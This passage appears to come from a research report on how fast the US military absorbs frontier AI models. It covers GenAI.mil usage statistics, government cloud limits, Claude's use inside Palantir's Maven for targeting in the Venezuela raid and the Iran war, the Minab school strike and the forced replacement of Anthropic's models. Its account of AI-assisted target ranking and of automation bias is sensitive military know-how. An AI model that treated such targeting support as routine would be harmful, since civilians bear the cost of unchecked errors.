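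A model can also be available on a government cloud while the military forbids its use. The AWS newsletter that reported GPT-5.4's approval also advertised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in GovCloud, which serves civilian agencies and regulated companies as well as the military. Defense Department leadership had barred the model, so its availability in GovCloud doesn't count as a military arrival.

The gap is shorter for civilian agencies. According to Nextgov/FCW, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to federal customers on 10 July, but the Department of Health and Human Services got them only in late July and gave all its staff access to several of them.

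Even after a model reaches a government network, it may do less than the public version. GPT-4.1 can take in about a million tokens at once (a token is a short word or part of one). Microsoft lists that capacity as unavailable in Azure Government, where the standard limit was 128,000 tokens, about an eighth as much. A planner comparing documents that together exceeded that limit would have had to give them to the model in pieces.

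Capacity to serve many users at once can also be limited. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*, an older guide, set a maximum of 300,000 tokens a minute for GPT-4o on its standard request form. A 100-page report is perhaps 65,000 tokens, so a customer at that limit could have submitted four or five such reports a minute. That is enough for a small office but far too little for a large command. Customers who wanted reserved capacity, which Microsoft didn't offer by default, had to ask their account team.

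A model family's name can leave unclear which of its models has arrived. OpenAI's source described GPT-5.6 Terra to Vincent as the company's "most advanced model," but Nextgov/FCW describes Sol that way, and AWS calls Terra the balanced option. GovCloud's 46-day result was for Terra and Luna, the cheapest of the three. Sol, which OpenAI intends for software development and for biological and cybersecurity work, was not available until it reached Azure Government on day 62.

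The Department of War acknowledged in its launch announcement that ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil would get more features "over time." The official who complained to Vincent about being unable to build agents on the portal also said that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey." That same week, Microsoft opened a service for building agents to Azure Government customers. An office with its own Azure account and authorization could have had agents while people who relied on the portal were still waiting for them.

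Government users can also lose access to a model earlier than commercial customers. Microsoft planned to withdraw the first version of GPT-4o from Azure Government on 31 March 2026, while some commercial customers could keep it until October. An office that started building a tool on it when the IL5 approval was granted would have had less than 19 months before it had to replace the model. If getting its own authorization and finishing the tool took a year, the office could have used the tool for about seven months.

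### When the government gets a model first

A few government specialists see new models before the public does. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before release. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June 2026, around two weeks before the public release, and said the process included "engagement with the U.S. government," according to Nextgov/FCW.

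Testing of this kind isn't military adoption, because evaluators use the model only to learn what it can do, such as whether it can help someone write a computer virus. Staff officers don't get a tool from the testing, and work on data connections and training hasn't started. The testing may shorten later steps if the security officials who approve military systems can reuse the results, but nothing in the public accounts of ChatGPT Mil suggests that they did. GPT-5.6 had gone through its government preview and still wasn't on GenAI.mil two months later.

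Intelligence and cyber units may adopt frontier models sooner, because finding weaknesses in software is part of their normal work. If the reports are right, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for this purpose before the model's public release. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had already ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products.

The exception is likely to last. A laboratory has most reason to hold back a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and such a model is most useful to professionals who attack and defend networks. The White House has been paying attention to cybersecurity too, and its fact sheet describes a separate executive order of June 2026 as a measure to strengthen it and protect critical infrastructure with American AI. An agency like the NSA also has its own secure computers and experts, and can try out a model with a small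 team without first preparing a chat service for three million people.

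## Do military staff use the models they are given?

By September 2026, about half of the US Defense Department's workforce had tried GenAI.mil, and perhaps one person in six was using it nearly every day. The second figure is the better measure of absorption, but it is one official's rough estimate.

The GenAI.mil portal launched abruptly on 9 December 2025. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers that day, and that people in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked them. Hegseth wrote to the whole force the same day, telling everyone to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work "immediately." By early February, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, every service except the Coast Guard had adopted the portal as its main AI platform,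 and the Navy had made it the required platform.

### What the user counts measure

GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months and had almost 1.7 million by the start of July, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Officials call them "unique users" or say that they "have used" the portal. Stanley, the CDAO's head, said in June that over half the department had "touched it," according to GovCIO Media. The user count is a running total, so it includes a clerk who asked one question in December on the same terms as an officer who works in the portal all day, and it can't fall even if everyone stops using the portal.

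The number of prompts (the questions and instructions people type in) is a better measure of use than the number of users. In May 2026, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* cited a Pentagon post that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. Some people were using the portal heavily, so many others probably tried it a few times and stopped.

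Three weeks later, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). At one prompt each per day, they would have typed 57 million prompts in 38 days. He probably meant that 1.5 million had used it at some point.

James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, was more careful in September, when he said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million were "power users," who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He didn't say how he arrived at the half-million figure. Through May, the portal had handled about half a million prompts per working day, which would be only one prompt each for half a million daily users. Either heavy use grew a great deal over the summer or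 his estimate is too high.

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a senior official's figure that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, because a portal can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since officials had been giving it since July, or the weekly figure may count some people more than once. If two million different people did use the portal in one week, that would be much stronger evidence of regular use than any running total.

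The number of users before the launch is also uncertain. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, and Stanley said 60,000. Earlier in 2025 Michael had put the number below 50,000, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But NIPRGPT alone, an experimental Air Force chatbot, had drawn 80,000 users by September 2024, as Albon reported in *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (2024). Officials may be comparing regular users before the launch with everyone who has logged in since. Use clearly jumped, but "from 80,000 to 1.7 million" probably overstates the increase.

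Pressure from leaders also raises the count. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research directorate, said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were "pressurized to use it." People who log in on their boss's orders have reached stage 4, availability, but not necessarily stage 6, routine use. The 100,000 agents are also weak evidence of routine use, because staff could build one without writing code and the figure includes any that their makers tried once and forgot.

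Glassman was not very concerned about the share of staff using the portal. He pointed out that the department employs many mechanics, who don't spend the day at a keyboard. The sixth of the workforce that uses the portal could include a large share of the people who write documents for a living.

### What people use it for

Most of the early uses were clerical. In the first days after the launch, service members told DefenseScoop they had used the model to draft award packages, emails, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and found that it covered things he hadn't thought of. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans, though they lacked the terms used in military doctrine and contained some "AI slop."

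Opinions of the product varied just as much. A senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the force had received. Another defense official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was shutting down. Most of these people spoke anonymously and none had used the portal for long, so the interviews show a range of opinion but not how common each view was.

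The official who told Vincent about doing four hours' work in 20 minutes at home complained more specifically that the portal lacked programming access, agents and a link to email. Without programming access, an office can't write a script that sends 300 maintenance reports to the model and files the answers, so somebody has to upload the reports and save the results by hand. Without a link to email, users have to copy each message into the chat window and the reply back out.

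Yet in July Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' AI work, had listed custom agents and programming access among the portal's features, according to MeriTalk. He added that wider programming access was coming soon. Some offices probably got these features well before others. Or the official may have had them without knowing it, which would be a failure of training rather than software.

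### Data, computing and connections

Even a well-designed tool is of limited use if it can't get the data it needs. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how AI might help resupply Army artillery and missile units with ammunition and plan each day's air missions, a process that takes 72 hours. It concluded that access to data was the main obstacle in both cases and software development a lesser one. Much of the data exists only at individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself.

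Suppose a planner wants to know which artillery batteries will run short of shells tomorrow. A model could do the arithmetic in seconds, but first the planner has to email a dozen units, wait for their slides and reconcile figures given in shells with figures given in pallets. If collecting and reconciling the data takes three hours and the arithmetic used to take 20 minutes, the model saves less than a tenth of the total time.

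The department has started to fix this. Stanley said that the War Data Platform, which gives AI applications a standard way to get data, added dozens of new feeds during the war with Iran. According to the Department of War, the CDAO also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto GenAI.mil in June. That should help staff answer questions about regulations, but not about shells.

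Computing power is scarcest on the networks that hold the most sensitive data. On the public internet, a cloud company can give a busy customer processors that other customers aren't using, but an air-gapped cloud has only the processors inside it. If every analyst uses the model at once during a crisis, they have to wait, or administrators have to ration access or switch them to a smaller model. DefenseScoop reports that the department requested close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure for fiscal 2027.

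Stanley worries about capacity on every network. "We don't have the capacity," he said in September, according to Harper, and he wanted staff to use models no larger than the job required. That is sensible, but it means some users won't get the frontier model even after it arrives. At the same conference, Mazol promised frontier models for the Secret and Top Secret networks and for special access programs, where access is even more restricted. These will all need their own processors.

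In the field, a poor connection often keeps staff from using the models. GenAI.mil runs in data centers, so a unit can't use it while an enemy is jamming its communications. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer, raised this problem with DefenseScoop. The problem is real, though he has an interest in emphasizing it because his company sells AI for places without a reliable cloud connection. A unit can carry a smaller model on its own computers, but that model will generally be less capable and will need its own security approval. Soldiers may therefore learn to rely on a tool at their home base that they lose when they deploy.

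### Training and rules

The portal opened without formal training. One defense official told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw on stored web pages by default, which could contaminate answers that had to come from verified military sources. Users could turn this off, but a beginner wouldn't know the setting existed or why it mattered. An untrained user may also ask one badly worded question, get a useless answer and give up.

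DefenseScoop reported that 50,000 people had signed up for training by June and that others were on a waiting list. That was about 3 percent of the people who had used the portal. Clark said in July that some Marines "just jump in and use it" while others were very hesitant, and he called training the key to adoption. He wanted leaders to walk people through uses that fit their jobs, which takes much longer than a general introduction.

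Unclear rules discourage careful staff most. In December, staff knew they mustn't upload personal data, but several didn't know who could see their questions or whether the companies would train models on those questions. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until somebody told him exactly which tasks it was for. Others asked whether AI could prepare the risk assessment for a rifle range, and who would be to blame if a mistake in it led to an injury.

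ISOO (2026), the office that oversees how federal agencies handle classified information, issued guidance in March on using AI with classified and controlled material. In June, Michael said the department's own policies were "written out clearly" and compared them to the rules for a web browser. The comparison works for rules about what people may type in, but not for the rifle range case, because a chatbot can write the assessment that an officer then has to sign, while a browser only finds documents.

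### Using tools from outside

Some staff have used unapproved AI. Before GenAI.mil, service members drafted routine documents on public chatbots, and one official worried that military data could leak to the companies that run them. An expert quoted by ITPro recalled reports that Pentagon staff used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for days before the department blocked it.

The portal doesn't seem to have ended the use of unauthorized AI tools. In June 2026, six months after the portal opened, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned about these tools, known as "shadow AI," according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. Congress has also ordered the department to assess the cybersecurity risks of both authorized and unauthorized AI software. Neither the warning nor the order shows how many people use unauthorized tools.

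People who break a security rule to use a chatbot presumably want one quite badly, although many of those who tried DeepSeek may just have been curious about a product in the news. The official who paid for Claude at home is better evidence of unmet demand, because GenAI.mil was free at work. That official didn't say whether the work at home involved government documents, so using Claude may not have broken any rule.

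### Does it improve the work?

Officials say AI saves a great deal of time. Michael described a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. The Department of War says staff have cut many tasks "from months to days." Glassman recalled that a short-handed team used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and told him the report was their best in five years. But the team was judging its own work, and Michael didn't say whether his five hours included checking the draft. Fortune (2026) reasonably concluded that the quality of the work was still unclear.

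Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, any more than there were when word processors replaced typewriters. He is probably right about the department as a whole, but a single office could learn a lot by writing 20 routine reports with AI and 20 without, timing both, and asking readers to grade them without knowing which were which.

The Air Force has come closer to a proper test. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week experiments in which companies build planning tools and military crews work on the same kinds of problem. Two of the experiments, DASH 2 and DASH 3, have published numbers, and six company teams and one Air Force team built tools for each. The DASH 2 figures below come from The War Zone, and the DASH 3 figures come from Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

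| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon and the aircraft or other platform carrying it to a target | Plan a course of action, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft to another base |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by AI | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's results | 3 options | 48 percent of options viable |
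| AI's results | 10 options, not all viable | 97 percent of options viable, for the best tool |

The gain in speed is too large to doubt, but the evidence on quality is weaker, and accounts of DASH 2 disagree. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times more options. The table's figures of ten options and three come from a Space Force general who took part. He also said people had to check the AI's plans. One kind of error was choosing a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, far more than any staff could check.

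DASH 3 compared the best AI tool with typical human performance, so the win for AI is less clear than it looks. The organizers had also made the test hard for people. Most participants had trained for air operations, and they got about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could read them. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to do that work first, and CSET describes the data there as scattered across units.

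None of the companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operations, and drawing up options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. The published accounts don't identify the AI models behind the tools, so the results can't be credited to frontier models in particular. Researchers used a better design in a later DASH, comparing crews' runs with and without the companies' software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes that experiment but gives no times or error rates.

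The best-known figure on military AI and productivity comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but nobody ran the same exercise with and without the software. The hundredfold difference can't all be due to AI, because satellites and networks had also improved since 2003 and an exercise is easier than a war. The AI that Probasco describes is mostly image recognition, and she does not mention chatbots.

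Her account is more useful on how the corps got soldiers to use the software. Developers and soldiers worked in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, and the commanding general judged progress by how efficiently the unit found and struck targets. When soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse in changing weather, they worked with its developers to improve it. But the department can't provide a team of engineers for every office that uses a portal meant for three million people. CSET suggests a smaller version of the corps's approach, in which the CDAO would pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands.

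## How quickly have models entered live operations, and how quickly can they be replaced?

The US military was using Claude in a war just under 16 months after the model became available on a classified network. Anthropic and Palantir said Claude became available in Palantir's Secret-level environment in early November 2024, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Most reports of Claude's use in that war rely on unnamed sources. The best confirmation comes from Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, who said in March that it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

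The US military used Claude in an operation before the Iran war, which was Claude's first major war according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports cited in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* say the military used Claude in the raid through a Palantir system, which CSIS doesn't identify. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* cites Washington Post sources who said the military used the platform containing Claude "to counter terrorist plots" during the capture. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used its AI.

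| Counting from | To the Venezuela raid, early January 2026 | To the Iran war, 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Claude 3, 4 March 2024 | 22 months | 24 months |
| Public release of Claude 3.5, 20 June 2024 | 18 months | 20 months |
| Arrival in Palantir's Secret-level environment, early November 2024 | 14 months | Just under 16 months |

The first two rows may not describe any model used in live operations. Anthropic released newer versions throughout 2025, and the press accounts don't specify which one Maven was running. The version in use in February could have been only a few months old if Palantir had kept up with the releases, or nearly two years old if it hadn't. The last row is more reliable because it measures how long the whole line of models took to enter live operations.

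Even the last row probably overstates the delay, since a military can't use a model in a war before the war starts. Two of the Post's sources said that over the previous year Claude in Maven had become a daily tool in most US military units, which would put routine use in 2025. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. That is less than 3 percent of the department's three million people, which makes "most units" hard to believe. The sources may have been thinking of headquarters.

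On 9 March, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a status that brings secure funding.

### What Claude did in Maven

Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Staff can pick a target there, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and order the strike. Much of Maven's AI is still the image recognition it started with. Staff use ordinary English to question the language model that works on top of it.

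CSIS, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes several uses of the language model. One tool analyzes documents users upload, another provides assistants with access to an organization's own information, and a third helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can search thousands of detections from the image software for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

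*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a more direct role in targeting. Commanders could ask Maven, with Claude inside it, to list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave precise coordinates. But both accounts describe the combined system, so they don't establish which part of the work Claude did. The coordinates, for instance, probably came from the image software or an existing database.

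Claude could not fire a weapon. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It had no connection to "effectors," the systems that carry out actions in the real world. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said humans would always make the final decisions, RTÉ reported. Still, someone who had just read Claude's summary could order a strike in the same software with a few clicks.

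### More than 1,000 targets in a day

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS, which says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Vision of Humanity attributes the 1,000 figure to Central Command. That figure fits the White House's later count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The tenfold comparison is harder to judge because CSIS doesn't explain how it was calculated.

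The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has and how long it has prepared. Armed forces normally open a war by striking targets they have studied in advance. Maven may have saved much of the work of matching those targets with weapons, but the count of 1,000 strikes doesn't measure how much.

An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Even if that is right, choosing targets 50 times faster does not give a force more missiles.

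### The school in Minab

On the first day, a US cruise missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare puts the toll at more than 170, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and had not published it by late October. The known findings come from officials who spoke to journalists. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a US press report from 19 September, gives the most detail. Satellite images had long shown that the site had changed, and pictures from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. US intelligence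 analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

The same officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on potential targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. That may well be correct under the contract, but it means some users were counting on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

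Bloomberg's investigation also listed staffing cuts among the causes. Erfan (2026) repeats the full list in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but AI is the only cause given in the headline.

Accounts of AI's role have changed over time. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error in wartime. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts could all be true, since people failed to correct the record, the software passed it on, and other people failed to check it. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is compatible with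 all of these accounts.

None of them specifies Claude's role. The image software, an old database entry or the language model could have put the school on the list. Claude might have ranked the site or summarized its file, or nobody might have used Claude on it. No language model could have used the 2019 warning if Maven had no access to the system that held it.

Minab suggests that a military can reach the stages of absorption in a dangerous order. Maven was in live operations (stage 7) before some of its users had learned what it did and didn't check (stage 6), and while important data was still unconnected (a failure at stage 5). CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but after Minab that claim needs evidence.

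### Seven months to remove Claude

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on contract terms. He gave agencies six months to phase them out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Hegseth also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to stop using Claude in military work. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon set a limit of 180 days, which put the deadline around the end of August.

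The removal is a natural experiment in how fast a military can replace a model. A military usually changes models when it suits the staff, so the time it takes may just reflect a lack of urgency. This time the department had a presidential order and a fixed deadline.

The Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 25 "power users" in early March, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In early June, Tech Times reported that the choice of a replacement was still unsettled. On 10 September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

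Maven's switch therefore probably finished in early summer, about four months after the order. The department as a whole missed its deadline, with a tenth of the work still to do on day 195. Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth may have been the hardest.

By mid-October the Pentagon had apparently finished removing Anthropic's models. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used them and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026). Complete removal thus took at most seven and a half months. It continued through contradictory court rulings. A judge struck down the blacklisting in August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and an appeals court upheld it in September (Federal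 Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The switch from Claude to new models was faster than some people had expected. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The new models probably saved time by inheriting approvals from the environments that had hosted Claude, and senior officials badly wanted the switch to succeed. An office that changes models without the president's attention may have to wait longer.

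The department would have had less to do if Maven had already offered a second model. Michael said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor." Microsoft had authorizations for GPT-4o on its Secret and Top Secret clouds by early February 2025, so Ma's report that Claude was until recently the only AI model authorized in classified settings can't be literally true. But that second model was at stage 3, and the department needed one at stage 5, because a model on Microsoft's cloud was of little use to someone working in Maven until Palantir had connected it.

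### Why the swap is quick and the rebuilding slow

Replacing Claude took months because staff and developers had built so much around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," and Palantir says its software can work with many models. But Air Force Times reported that Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers stood to lose agents they had made for sifting large amounts of data. In some offices, staff had gone back to searching data by hand with tools such as Excel.

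Suppose an intelligence team has Claude read 200 reports every night and fill in a table with each site's name, location and latest image date. When a report gives no date, Claude writes "unknown," and a second program warns the team about every site with that entry. The team then switches to a model that reads the reports just as well but leaves missing dates blank, so the warnings stop.

An engineer can fix this in ten minutes by changing the prompt, but might take a week to notice it, because the software still runs and the table looks normal. If the team has 40 workflows and one engineer needs three days to test and repair each, the work takes 120 working days, or almost six months, even if the new model took an afternoon to install.

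*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a remedy similar to the Navy's middleware. Every model's output would be converted to a common format before other software used it, and the military would own the layer that assigns tasks to models and checks the results. That layer could reject the blank date. However, the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. A common format also catches only errors of form, so the table would still look fine if the new model misread one report in 50.

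Wei and Shu also suggest testing whether a mission can continue when a supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. The events of 2026 tested this only mildly. Hegseth's announcement said Anthropic would keep providing its services for the time being, and the military kept using Claude against Iran after blacklisting the company. If Anthropic had cut off access overnight in March, Maven's maps and image recognition could have kept working, but its users might have had no language model for more than a month.

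The seven months also include some deliberate delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach a deal. A contractor said career IT staff hated the order because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." Staff would probably resist an ordinary upgrade less, but they would also be under less pressure to complete it.

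### Learning which mistakes to expect

Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to hand over too much to machines), worried that switching models would bring "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages." Each model makes its own typical mistakes, and people who have used Claude for months know which questions it handles badly and which answers to check. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Scientific American adds that power users, who built the most elaborate workflows around the old model, are the most exposed.

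Her warning was a forecast, and the department hasn't published error rates from before and after the switch to test it against. It is plausible and should also apply to new versions from the same company, though probably less strongly. A military that replaced its model every month might keep its operators permanently in the early stages. Measuring the lag from release dates leaves out this effect, so the shortest possible lag may not be best for targeting work.

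### Did users prefer the replacements?

Michael said in September that the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude. But in March, the people Reuters interviewed had said that officials widely considered Claude more capable than its rivals, and one contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Neither side's account is very reliable. Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had predicted a smooth switch, so he had reason to defend that prediction. The people who praised Claude had put months of work into it, and some may have barely tried the alternatives. Sankar, who claimed there was no disruption, works for a company whose Maven contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. He may be right about Maven, but some offices went back to Excel, which certainly disrupted their staff's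 work.

The two sides were also comparing different products. By September, users were judging a recent ChatGPT against a Claude that the department was phasing out and had little reason to update. They could reasonably have preferred Claude in March and ChatGPT six months later just because the newer model was better. If so, their preference supports updating models promptly more than it supports choosing OpenAI.

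The trial with 25 power users could provide better evidence because the department set it up to compare several models over the same period, but the department hasn't published the results. Even if it does, a preference for one model won't show which makes fewer mistakes. To find that out, the department would need to run the models on the same tasks and check their answers.

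## Are other armed forces faster or slower?

Israel's army began buying GPT-4 about five months after the model's public release and nine months before Microsoft finished installing it for US intelligence agencies. The Israeli case is the closest match to the American record, though nobody outside the army knows which network the model ran on. Ukraine gets new drones to its soldiers far faster than the United States could, but drones use narrow AI or none. China's armed forces were asking for tools built on DeepSeek about two months after the company released its R1 model, but it is mostly unknown whether anyone uses those tools. NATO and Britain publish some figures on how long it takes to sign a contract, but few on what happens afterwards.

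| Armed force | What the figure measures | Time | Stage at the end | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | GPT-4's release to the army's first purchases | About 5 months | 2, contract | Good for purchases (leaked records), weak for use |
| China | DeepSeek R1's release to an early request for tools | About 2 months | None yet | Good for intent, very weak for use |
| Ukraine | A unit's order for drones to delivery | 9 days on average | 4, availability | The ministry's own figure, and not for frontier models |
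| NATO | Requirement for Maven to purchase | 6 months | 2, contract | NATO's own statement |
| Britain | Average time to award a contract in one program | 50 days | 2, contract | The ministry's own figure |

It would be a mistake to rank the rows, because the clocks start and stop at different points.

### Israel after October 2023

+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that the Israeli army started buying GPT-4 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in August 2023. The date comes from commercial records leaked from Israel's Defense Ministry and from files of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the army's monthly use of Azure's AI services rose to seven times its level in the month before the attack. By March 2024 it was 64 times that level.

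*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, put the increase by March 2024 at nearly 200-fold. The two investigations used different starting points, and the army was probably using so little before the war that a small change in the starting point made a large difference to the result. The multiples show that use rose sharply, but not how much of the army's work involved AI, since an office that goes from ten questions a day to 640 has also increased its use 64-fold.

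Frontier models made up a minority of the AI services the ministry bought from Microsoft over the first year of the war. GPT-4 accounted for about a quarter, and translation for about half. Roughly a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, but the records don't show whether those purchases included GPT-4.

The Israeli army turned to commercial clouds because it had run out of computing power. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded its central computing unit, said the ground invasion of Gaza in late October 2023 overwhelmed the army's own systems. Between that October and June 2024, the defense ministry paid Microsoft, already a supplier, $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support, or more than $500 an hour. An intelligence officer said Microsoft's developers were "already working with the unit." Offices that log on to GenAI.mil don't get comparable engineering support.

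An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he used Azure to search large collections of text, for example to find conversations between two people in a 50-page document. Staff could then check the results against the army's own targeting systems, so commercial AI had reached live operations (stage 7). If soldiers were using GPT-4 this way in the autumn of 2023, it reached that stage about seven months after its public release, compared with 22 months between the release of Claude 3 and the Venezuela raid. But the Microsoft data doesn't identify which OpenAI models the army used, and the war happened to begin soon after GPT-4 came out.

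OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, five months after the Israeli army's purchases began. The army bought the model from Microsoft, and OpenAI says it has no partnership with Israel's military. This suggests that a developer's restrictions can be a weak barrier when another company sells its model.

The speed caused problems. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues about targeting errors based on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although an Arabic speaker is supposed to check them. The army says its AI tools make intelligence more accurate. According to Fortune, Microsoft later acknowledged supplying the military and said it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. That is only mildly reassuring, since a supplier can see little of what a customer does on an isolated network.

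### What Chinese procurement notices show

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek released R1 this way in January 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

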